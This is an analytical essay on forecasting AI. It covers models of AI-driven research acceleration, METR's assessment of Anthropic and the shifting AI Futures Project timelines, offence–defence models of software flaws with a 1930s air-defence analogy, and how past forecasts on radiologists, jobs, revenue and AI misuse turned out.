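If *λ* is larger than *β*, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If *λ* is smaller, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

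| *λ* − *β* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Result after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | takes 13% less time | infinite after about 46 months |
| 0 | takes the same time | 20 doublings, or a million-fold |
| −0.2 | takes 15% more time | 10 doublings, or 1,000-fold |

No real quantity can become infinite, so in the first row the equation must stop working before month 46. A forecaster can't use it to predict when that will happen or how capable AI will be by then.

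The choice between the rows depends on numbers that are very hard to measure. When progress is steady, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. If software has improved threefold a year while effort doubled, the ratio is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and full automation would accelerate progress. If effort grew fourfold a year instead, the ratio is about 0.8 and progress would slow after full automation. Two economists could easily disagree by this much about the growth of effort, because it includes both people and the computing power they use for experiments. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

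Experiments also need computing power, and automation supplies researchers but not chips. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only √2. Progress then accelerates only if *λ* is more than twice *β*.

The limit could be stricter still if one kind of work can't replace another. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, made a model of research speed-up. In a discussion of that model, a reader considered researchers who spend half their time on something other than coding. If every bit of useful code needs a matching amount of that other work, even instant coding can at most double their output. But AI can learn to do the other work too, and researchers can look for experiments that need fewer chips.

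### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside an AI company has come to measuring this feedback. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys and documents about AI's contributions to research.

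The main estimate used an index that combines scores from many tests into a single number. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the result Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged overall that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

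The test scores don't measure how much of this speed-up AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause with some confidence, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

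The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also cautions that the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks.

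Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Full access would not end the argument either, because much of the hidden evidence, METR wrote, had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also reported that METR staff thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

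*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Training computation did not grow any faster, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

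The match is encouraging, but Cotra chose the equal weights for simplicity. The four-to-nine range becomes roughly three to five if labour accounts for two-thirds of research effort, and 8 to 27 if it accounts for one-third. METR also found the staff's own estimates hard to interpret.

### The AI Futures Model and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, built a simulation of the feedback between AI progress and AI research. As effective computation grows, AI gets better at writing code and then at "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Both make algorithms improve faster, which raises effective computation again. Nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, so the group runs the simulation many times with different values and gets a range of dates.

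The first version of the AI Futures Project's model, from December 2025, used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers. Its central estimates were May 2031 for that milestone and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's article on a Japanese technology site, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, personally expected AI to reach the programming milestone in late 2029. He moved that estimate to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

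By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons as a guide. It added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI was speeding up their programmers, and its dates became only slightly earlier. After METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates much earlier.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
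|---|---|---|
| December 2025, by the model | AI can replace a company's programmers | May 2031 |
| Around the same time, by Kokotajlo | AI can replace a company's programmers | late 2029 |
| April 2026, by Kokotajlo | AI can replace a company's programmers | mid-2028 |
| August 2026, by Kokotajlo | AI can replace the best AI researchers | even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026, by all the update's authors | AI can replace the best AI researchers | likely in 2027 |

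The last two rows concern a harder milestone than the first three, so the real change is larger than the difference between the dates. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The long-range model did badly on this unusually quick test.

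They then used several methods to make new forecasts of when AI could replace the best researchers. Extending employees' reports of how much AI was speeding them up gave mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. For the full model, they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027.

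These answers are close together partly because the methods share evidence, much of it from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Filtering leaves the forecast dependent on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and it doesn't correct whatever made the model wrong. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates moved later again. The group called its search for the error highly preliminary and could not find a firm explanation.

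By contrast, the mistake in *AI 2027*'s published graph of time horizons isn't evidence against the group's model. But because of it, readers who checked the forecast against the graph were checking the wrong prediction.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors were right to change their minds quickly when they saw strong evidence, and publishing their numbers let readers see the failure. But their central dates moved by more than three years in 11 months, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a year in the 2030s.

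### How long the growth can last

METR found no sign that computing power, experiments or data would hold back Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, although its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. That finding can't be assumed to hold over five to ten years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in five years and a million-fold in ten.

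Cheaper chips can supply only part of that growth. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year, then to stay on the trend, a company that spends $1 billion on training a model today would have to spend about $190 billion in five years. A few companies might be able to afford that. In ten years it would have to spend about $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

Growth in training computation will almost certainly slow before 2036, unless AI has already made the economy far larger or chips far cheaper. Capabilities could still grow at the old pace if algorithms improved fast enough to compensate. Whether they would depends largely on *λ* and *β*, and on how much researchers can learn without more chips for their experiments.

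## Why do strategic effects not follow directly from capabilities?

A forecaster who knew exactly what every AI system would be able to do in 2034 still wouldn't know who would use those systems, how soon, or how rivals would respond. British governments had a similar problem in the 1930s, when they tried to foresee what bombers would do to London.

### The bomber will always get through

On 10 November 1932, former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He was speaking in a debate on disarmament (Air & Space Forces Association, *The Bomber Will Always Get Through*, 2008). He argued that enemy aircraft could bomb any town within reach in the first five minutes of a war, and that the sky was too big to guard (reprinted in CSIS, *A Fear for the Future*, 2020).

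Officials had already begun to estimate the casualties they feared. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed fifty casualties per ton of bombs, based on German raids in 1917 and 1918. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, describes in *The Expected Consequences* how officials applied the same multiplier each time the Air Staff raised its estimate of German bomb loads. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments didn't know where the multiplier had come from. That year a government committee assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people. Another department later raised the multiplier to 72, based on reports of a few raids on Barcelona.

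Titmuss gives the actual figures in *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | 1937 assumption for 60 days | Whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 (implied by the multiplier) | about 71,000 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 | about 60,000 |
| Civilians injured | 1,200,000 | about 235,000 |
| Casualties per ton on large cities | 50 | 15 to 20 (night raids, 1940–41) |

Germany dropped about twice the weight of bombs that planners had assumed, though over five and a half years, and killed a tenth as many people as they had expected. Titmuss attributes the error mainly to the planners' estimate of casualties per ton, which had nothing to do with whether bombers reached their targets. Bombing had also made about 2.25 million people homeless by June 1941, far more than the planners had expected.

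Baldwin's claim failed because of radar, at first only in daylight. British scientists showed in 1935 that radio waves could detect aircraft. At a symposium published as the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991), Derek Wood described the system the air force had built around this discovery by July 1940. Coastal radar stations detected a raid while it was still gathering over France. They sent its range, position and height to a central room, where staff removed false and duplicate tracks and passed the rest to regional control rooms. Controllers then ordered fighters into the air and guided them to the raid by radio, while thousands of observers on the ground followed it inland. The air force designed the system to stop daylight raids or inflict losses too heavy for them to continue.

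Night raids were harder to stop, because a fighter pilot still had to find the bomber in the dark. Campbell reports in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* that German aircraft flew about 6,135 night sorties in September 1940 and that British fighters shot down four aircraft. Baldwin was almost right about night raids until 1941, when radar sets small enough to fit in a fighter and better control from the ground helped to end the bombing campaign.

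In a single month of 1940, the offence–defence balance favoured the defence by day and the attack by night, even though the bombers and the country they attacked were the same. A forecaster in 1932 could have known the exact speed, range and load of those bombers and still have failed to predict this difference.

### When both sides have the same tool

Attackers and defenders can often use the same AI system, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that its effects often don't cancel out. When both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker tends to gain at first and the defender later.

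Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border achieves little because invaders can go around it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. In 1944 the Allies could concentrate on a few Normandy beaches because Germany had to spread its troops along the coast. If both armies had been much larger, they suggest, Germany could have comfortably defended every likely beach.

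Software flaws follow the same pattern in their model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability *p* of finding any one of them. Their searches are independent, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can then exploit only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed:

exploitable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has repaired 1 of those, which leaves 9. At 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has repaired 25, which leaves 25. At 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has repaired 81, which leaves 9 again. A forecaster who knows only that AI will get better at finding flaws can't tell whether security will improve, because that depends on where *p* starts and how far it rises.

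Slow patching can remove the defender's eventual advantage. If defenders find flaws but repair only a share *s* of them before attackers use them, the number of exploitable flaws becomes 100*p*(1 − *sp*).

| Chance of finding each flaw | All repaired in time | Four-fifths | Half | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 74 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number of exploitable flaws keeps rising as *p* increases to 1. Any improvement in finding flaws that both sides share then helps the attacker.

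Open-source maintainers struggled to keep up with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same skill at finding flaws could therefore help a company defend its own code while helping attackers exploit the volunteer-run software that the company depends on. Rushed patches also seem to be breaking systems, given the November outages at Apple, Microsoft and other organisations described in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026).

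The model leaves out several other factors. Two AI systems may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If the correlation between the two sides' finds is 0.6 and repairs are instant, the number of exploitable flaws at *p* = 0.5 falls from 25 to ten. But defenders can help attackers by publishing what they find. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers suggest most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers turn an announcement or a patch into a working attack. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

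The defender does not gain a later advantage in every kind of conflict. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target, two missiles get through on average when ten missiles meet ten interceptors, and 200 get through when a thousand meet a thousand. To reverse this trend, the defender would have to fill the sky with enough interceptors to block every path, and they would probably get in each other's way first. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain.

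*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which attackers draw in other attackers for as long as a flaw stays open. Defenders must discover each flaw and then work through a queue of repairs. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if discovery and repair both outpace the growth in attackers. The relevant repair rate is the capacity left over after dealing with new flaws. If either discovery or repair is too slow, a few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attacks that the average becomes infinite.

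In this model, boosting both sides equally can make defenders fall behind. Suppose each attacker draws in three others a month and attackers leave at a rate of two a month, for a net growth rate of one. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of two a month, which is fast enough. AI then triples both recruitment and discovery, while attackers leave at the old rate. Discovery rises to six, but the attackers' growth rises to 9 − 2 = 7, so defenders can no longer keep up. Unlimited growth is a strong assumption, and in another version, where attackers gradually lose interest, the total stays finite. However attackers multiply in the model, a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping discovery and spare repair capacity equally fast, so spending the whole AI budget on finding flaws wastes some of it.

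### Who gets it first

The calculations so far mostly assume that both sides improve at the same time. If they don't, the attacker's chance of finding a flaw, *p*, differs from the defender's, *q*. If the defender immediately repairs the flaws it finds, the number of exploitable flaws is 100*p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find 10% of them at first and 90% eventually. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker can exploit an average of nine at the start and nine at the end. In between, the attacker can exploit 81 if it gets the better AI first, but only one if the defender does. A forecast of the starting and final capabilities would be identical in both cases, but a spy agency that steals a rival's military secrets while it has the better AI keeps them after the rival catches up. Dafoe warns that a first-strike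 advantage or a shift in power could tempt a great power into a preventive war, which might start long before the slower side could catch up.

The order in which two capabilities arrive is harder to predict than either date alone. Suppose a forecaster expects AI that repairs software in 2030 and AI that attacks it equally well in 2031, with a standard error of two years on each date. If the errors are independent, the attacking AI has about a 36% chance of coming first. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both dates depend on the general pace of AI, the chance falls to about 21%, which is still high for someone deciding how to protect a power grid. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 showed almost no ability to put milestones in the right order.

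People can also choose whether attackers or defenders get a capability first. Anthropic tried this by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between attack and defence as partly a result of such choices, along with choices about research funding and deployment standards. Anyone forecasting the balance in 2034 therefore also has to forecast what companies and governments will decide, and whether a rival will release a similar model before defenders have finished securing their systems.

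### How fast organisations change

Britain took five years to get from the first radar experiment to a working air defence, with government funding and with war approaching. Much of the work was organisational. The air force put the whole country on one map grid, standardised its procedures for plotting raids and practised them day and night. According to Campbell, it also spent months learning to guide fighters towards bombers before it had radar to use in the exercises. By April 1937, it could guide fighters to within three miles of a bomber that kept changing course, succeeding in 17 of 20 trials.

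In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When AI finds flaws in software, for example, the bottleneck can move to patching them. Hendrix and Faler report that after Mythos found flaws in Bank of America's systems, the bank brought in 1,000 contractors to patch them.

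The main reply is that AI research may need very little adoption by outsiders. A company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers to trust it or regulators to approve it, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has already sped up progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. A company whose AI does all its research still needs outsiders to supply chips and electricity, and would need many more of them to turn a scientific lead into submarines or factories.

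The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's impact is most convincing for effects that require millions of people to work differently, such as faster economic growth. It is weaker for espionage, cyberattacks and AI research, where a few hundred people with one very good model might be enough. Several of the most dangerous strategic properties are in the second group, so evidence that offices adopt AI slowly shouldn't reassure a defence ministry much.

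Slow adoption can favour attackers over defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality. A hospital can't install a security program that might shut down its equipment by mistake, but a criminal gang can use unreliable tools because it loses little if most of its attacks fail.

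### Rivals adapt, and act on what they believe

In February 1936 a government committee considered a prediction by Robert Watson-Watt, who led Britain's radar research. He thought that if radar worked well in good weather, an enemy would attack at night or through cloud instead. Germany switched mainly to night bombing in September 1940. Watson-Watt had forecast this four and a half years ahead by asking how an opponent would respond to the new capability. His team began work on radar for night fighters soon after the forecast, but even with this warning it wasn't ready in time.

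People also respond to what they think a technology can do, which may be very different from what it can do. Before 1914 the European powers knew about machine guns and barbed wire. According to a common account, which Garfinkel and Dafoe repeat, they failed to see how far these favoured the defence. They went to war without expecting years of attrition. In 1940, after bombs badly damaged a radar station at Poling on the south coast, the British set up a mobile one in woods nearby. Its signal was weaker, but Wood says that German listeners across the Channel heard it and thought the system was still intact.

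Beliefs matter even more for nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on each side expecting that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. In the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered AI that could help find hidden missile launchers and submarines. They argued that its effect could depend as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

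For example, suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and its rival's AI can find 90 of them. The remaining ten might be enough to deter an attack. But if the country's generals believe the AI can find 99, they may decide to launch at the first warning of an attack, so a false alarm could start a war. A forecaster could not learn of this danger from a test showing that the AI finds 90% of launchers. The country might also respond by building decoys, and the 90% figure would soon be out of date. Geist and Lohn thought AI could also help stability, for instance by giving leaders better intelligence about their rivals' actions.

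A correct forecast of the offence–defence balance doesn't settle whether war becomes more likely. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. James Fearon suggested that easier attack might also make the outcome of a war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one. Measuring AI systems can't resolve this dispute, and Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately take no side in it.

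### Forecasts that change the outcome

Wood thinks the fear that bombers would always get through was one reason Britain built its air defences. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because people acted on it. Titmuss likewise attributes part of the gap between expected and actual casualties to the government's measures to protect civilians, which the high casualty forecasts had encouraged. But those forecasts also led officials to focus on the wrong problems. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities, while the scale of homelessness the following year surprised officials.

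A forecast can score badly because people acted on it and prevented the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a national power grid by 2032. The government believes the forecast and passes strict rules, which cut the chance to 10%, and no shutdown happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. Someone who had said 10% from the start would score 0.01, even though a government that relied on that forecast would have left the country in much more danger.

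A forecaster can try to account for how people will react to the forecast. If an event has a 60% chance of happening when nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point, then publishing 60% lowers the chance to 30%. Publishing 40% lowers it to 40%, so 40% is the only forecast that matches the resulting chance.

Investment can instead make a forecast self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues say that models based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. Suppose investors will pay for a huge data centre only if forecasters give at least a 50% chance that it will produce transformative AI, and the true chance is 80% with the data centre and 20% without it. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would both be correct, because the first would bring in the money and the second would keep it away. Forecasters could not choose between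 them using evidence about the technology alone, because the true chance depends on which forecast they publish.

Investors and governments don't respond to forecasts according to neat rules, and most forecasts change nothing because few people with power read them. Forecasts are most likely to change the outcomes they predict when they are prominent and widely trusted, and those are the forecasts planners would most like to use.

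### Multiplying the steps

A strategic forecast usually depends on several things going a certain way. Take the claim that by 2034 AI will have made large companies harder to break into than they are now. One route to that result has five steps:

- AI can find nearly all the flaws in the software these companies use.
- Defenders get this AI at least as early as attackers.
- Companies install repairs within days.
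- Attackers don't make up their losses in other ways, such as bribing staff.
- Governments allow companies to keep using the AI.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The result would probably not come about this way, even though each step is likely. If the capability in the first step were certain, the chance would rise only to 41%.

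The calculation can easily mislead, though, because the steps are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 70% chance that governments and companies cooperate well, and each step has a 95% chance of happening if they do and a 45% chance if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now about 55%. The correct method is to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. Success at some steps can also make others less likely. As Britain's daytime defences improved, Germany became more likely to attack at night, so multiplying separate chances of stopping day raids and night raids would have given too optimistic an estimate.

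Other routes may lead to the same result. For instance, AI might rewrite old software to be more secure, leaving far fewer flaws to find. If that route also had a 33% chance of success and was independent of the first, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 55%.

Finally, a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Someone who splits an 80% step into two equally likely parts should give each part about 89%. If they split all five steps but leave every part at 80%, the overall probability falls from 33% to 11%, even though they are forecasting the same events.

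## How have forecasts of AI's economic, security and political effects turned out?

Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated what AI can do. But the best-known forecasts of its effects on jobs, crime and elections mostly predicted large changes that came late or haven't happened yet. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue are the main exception. Few people worded their forecasts precisely enough to score, so many of these judgments depend on how one interprets the forecasts.

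### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years".

The United States now has a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their number has grown by about 10% in ten years and that employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Other counts show faster growth. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) cites a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports growth of 55% at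 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Headcount alone is a weak test of demand, because training places limit how many people can enter the profession. If demand had collapsed, pay would probably have fallen first, but average pay rose 9% in a year, to $571,000 in 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by 2021. But the claim he put a date on was about AI's ability, and the evidence on that is more mixed. In 2017 a model called CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. General-purpose models did much worse on hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025) reported that radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of 50 difficult scans, trainees 45% and the best AI model 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and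 colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 51% for a newer model. So Hinton was wrong about 2021, at least for the whole range of scans that radiologists read. Models have improved greatly since those tests, so we can't tell from these scores whether his ten-year version came true in 2026.

Even an AI that read scans better than people might not have emptied the profession. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, gives several reasons:

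- Models do worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data, with accuracy falling by as much as 20 percentage points.
- Regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it.
- Radiologists in three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to a 2012 study.
- Doctors order more scans when scans become quicker.

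The last two reasons can more than cancel the savings. If AI took over all the image reading and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64). A 56% rise in demand would then keep every radiologist busy. Imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital systems. Some radiologists work remotely and do little except read scans, so AI could replace far more of their work, and the 36% figure may not apply to them.

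Mousa also describes earlier software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms, which did well in trials but disappointed in clinics. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancers.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks he had the direction right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. That is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2016. The New Republic's writer, a young doctor, knows a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like the original.

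### The 47% of jobs at risk

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations, and answered yes for 37. They fitted a statistical model relating these answers to nine features of a job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. They counted occupations with a probability of at least 70% as high risk.

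Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs it would be technically possible to automate, but many readers took this as a forecast of job losses. In the 2017 version of their paper, they wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". ITIF's *Oops* (2022), from an American think tank, describes their work as an estimate that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated" over 20 years, and declares it wrong after nine years. The misreading was partly Frey and Osborne's fault, because they also wrote that computers would probably replace workers in the high-risk occupations "relatively soon".

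Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, devised a fairer test. They asked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities helped to explain which US occupations grew or shrank relative to others between 2013 and 2018. They found that the probabilities explained nothing beyond what economists could already explain by sorting jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual. They also found some odd judgements among the original 70. For example, the panel had classed accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff and advise managers.

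This is good evidence against using the 47% to plan for the following five years. It is much weaker evidence about the whole forecast window, which runs to 2033, because the test ended before language models were of much use in offices. Other economists have published lower estimates of the jobs at risk. In 2018 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, put the share at 10% in the United States and 12% in Britain, according to the New Statesman. These figures can't show that 47% was wrong, because they are also estimates of a risk that hasn't been observed. Frey told the magazine he still thought his own estimate had the soundest method.

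Some of the study's narrower claims are easier to check. Frey and Osborne wrote that truck driving would "soon be automated", but driverless trucks began regular commercial runs in Texas only in 2025. They treated originality and skill in the fine arts as obstacles to automation, but by 2023 millions of people were using AI to write and illustrate. Their third obstacle, handling objects in cramped or awkward places, has remained harder to automate.

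### Revenue, growth and employment

Forecasters have underestimated how much people would pay for AI. The table compares three forecasts of annualised revenue, which is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year. The figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo, and from Todd.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at the end of 2025, in *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
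| The largest AI company in September 2026, in *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026, by superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Even the numbers in *AI 2027* were too low. The AI Digest's readers expected only about half the revenue that the leading companies earned in 2025. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. But Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

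Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, thinks they were right. The latest US figures broadly support this, although the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were investing so much in AI (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody does useful work with it, so output per hour is a better sign of whether AI is making workers more productive. It rose 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

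AI sales can double without changing economic output much. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US output, and many of the buyers are abroad. AI could still be worth more to its users than they pay for it, but a forecast of revenue can easily be too low while a forecast of economic growth is too high, or the reverse.

The International Business Times reported in December that workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed by raising profits, but workers' share was falling long before ChatGPT, and one quarter's figure can't separate AI's effect from other causes.

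In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It is too early to judge this forecast, and because he said "could", it would not strictly be wrong even if the losses had not happened by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently said AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

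*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains the most useful early forecasts about security. Its 26 authors considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. They warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The deadline is also uncertain, because one author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the University of Cambridge that the report covered the next five to ten years, which would give some of its predictions until February 2028.

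*Cyber attacks.* Criminals had long had to choose between sending crude scam emails to millions of people and writing convincing ones to a few. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off and to speed up the search for software flaws. At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of those surveyed at a hacking conference expected one within a year. Five years later, three months after ChatGPT's release, there was still little public evidence of serious AI-assisted attacks.

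Stronger evidence came soon afterwards. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues sent personalised test emails to 101 volunteers. Fully automated messages got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations. So the prediction was right about the direction, but it came true a year or more after the five-year deadline, though before the ten-year one.

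Brundage and colleagues also predicted who would suffer, which is closer to forecasting a strategic property. They expected large companies and governments to obtain AI defences first, leaving small firms, poor states and individuals exposed. In one of their scenarios, criminals use AI to spread ransomware that mostly fails against fully patched computers but infects hundreds of millions of older devices. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the split they described resembles the one in 2026 between companies that could patch their own code within weeks and volunteer maintainers who could not keep up. They chose not to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain in the long run.

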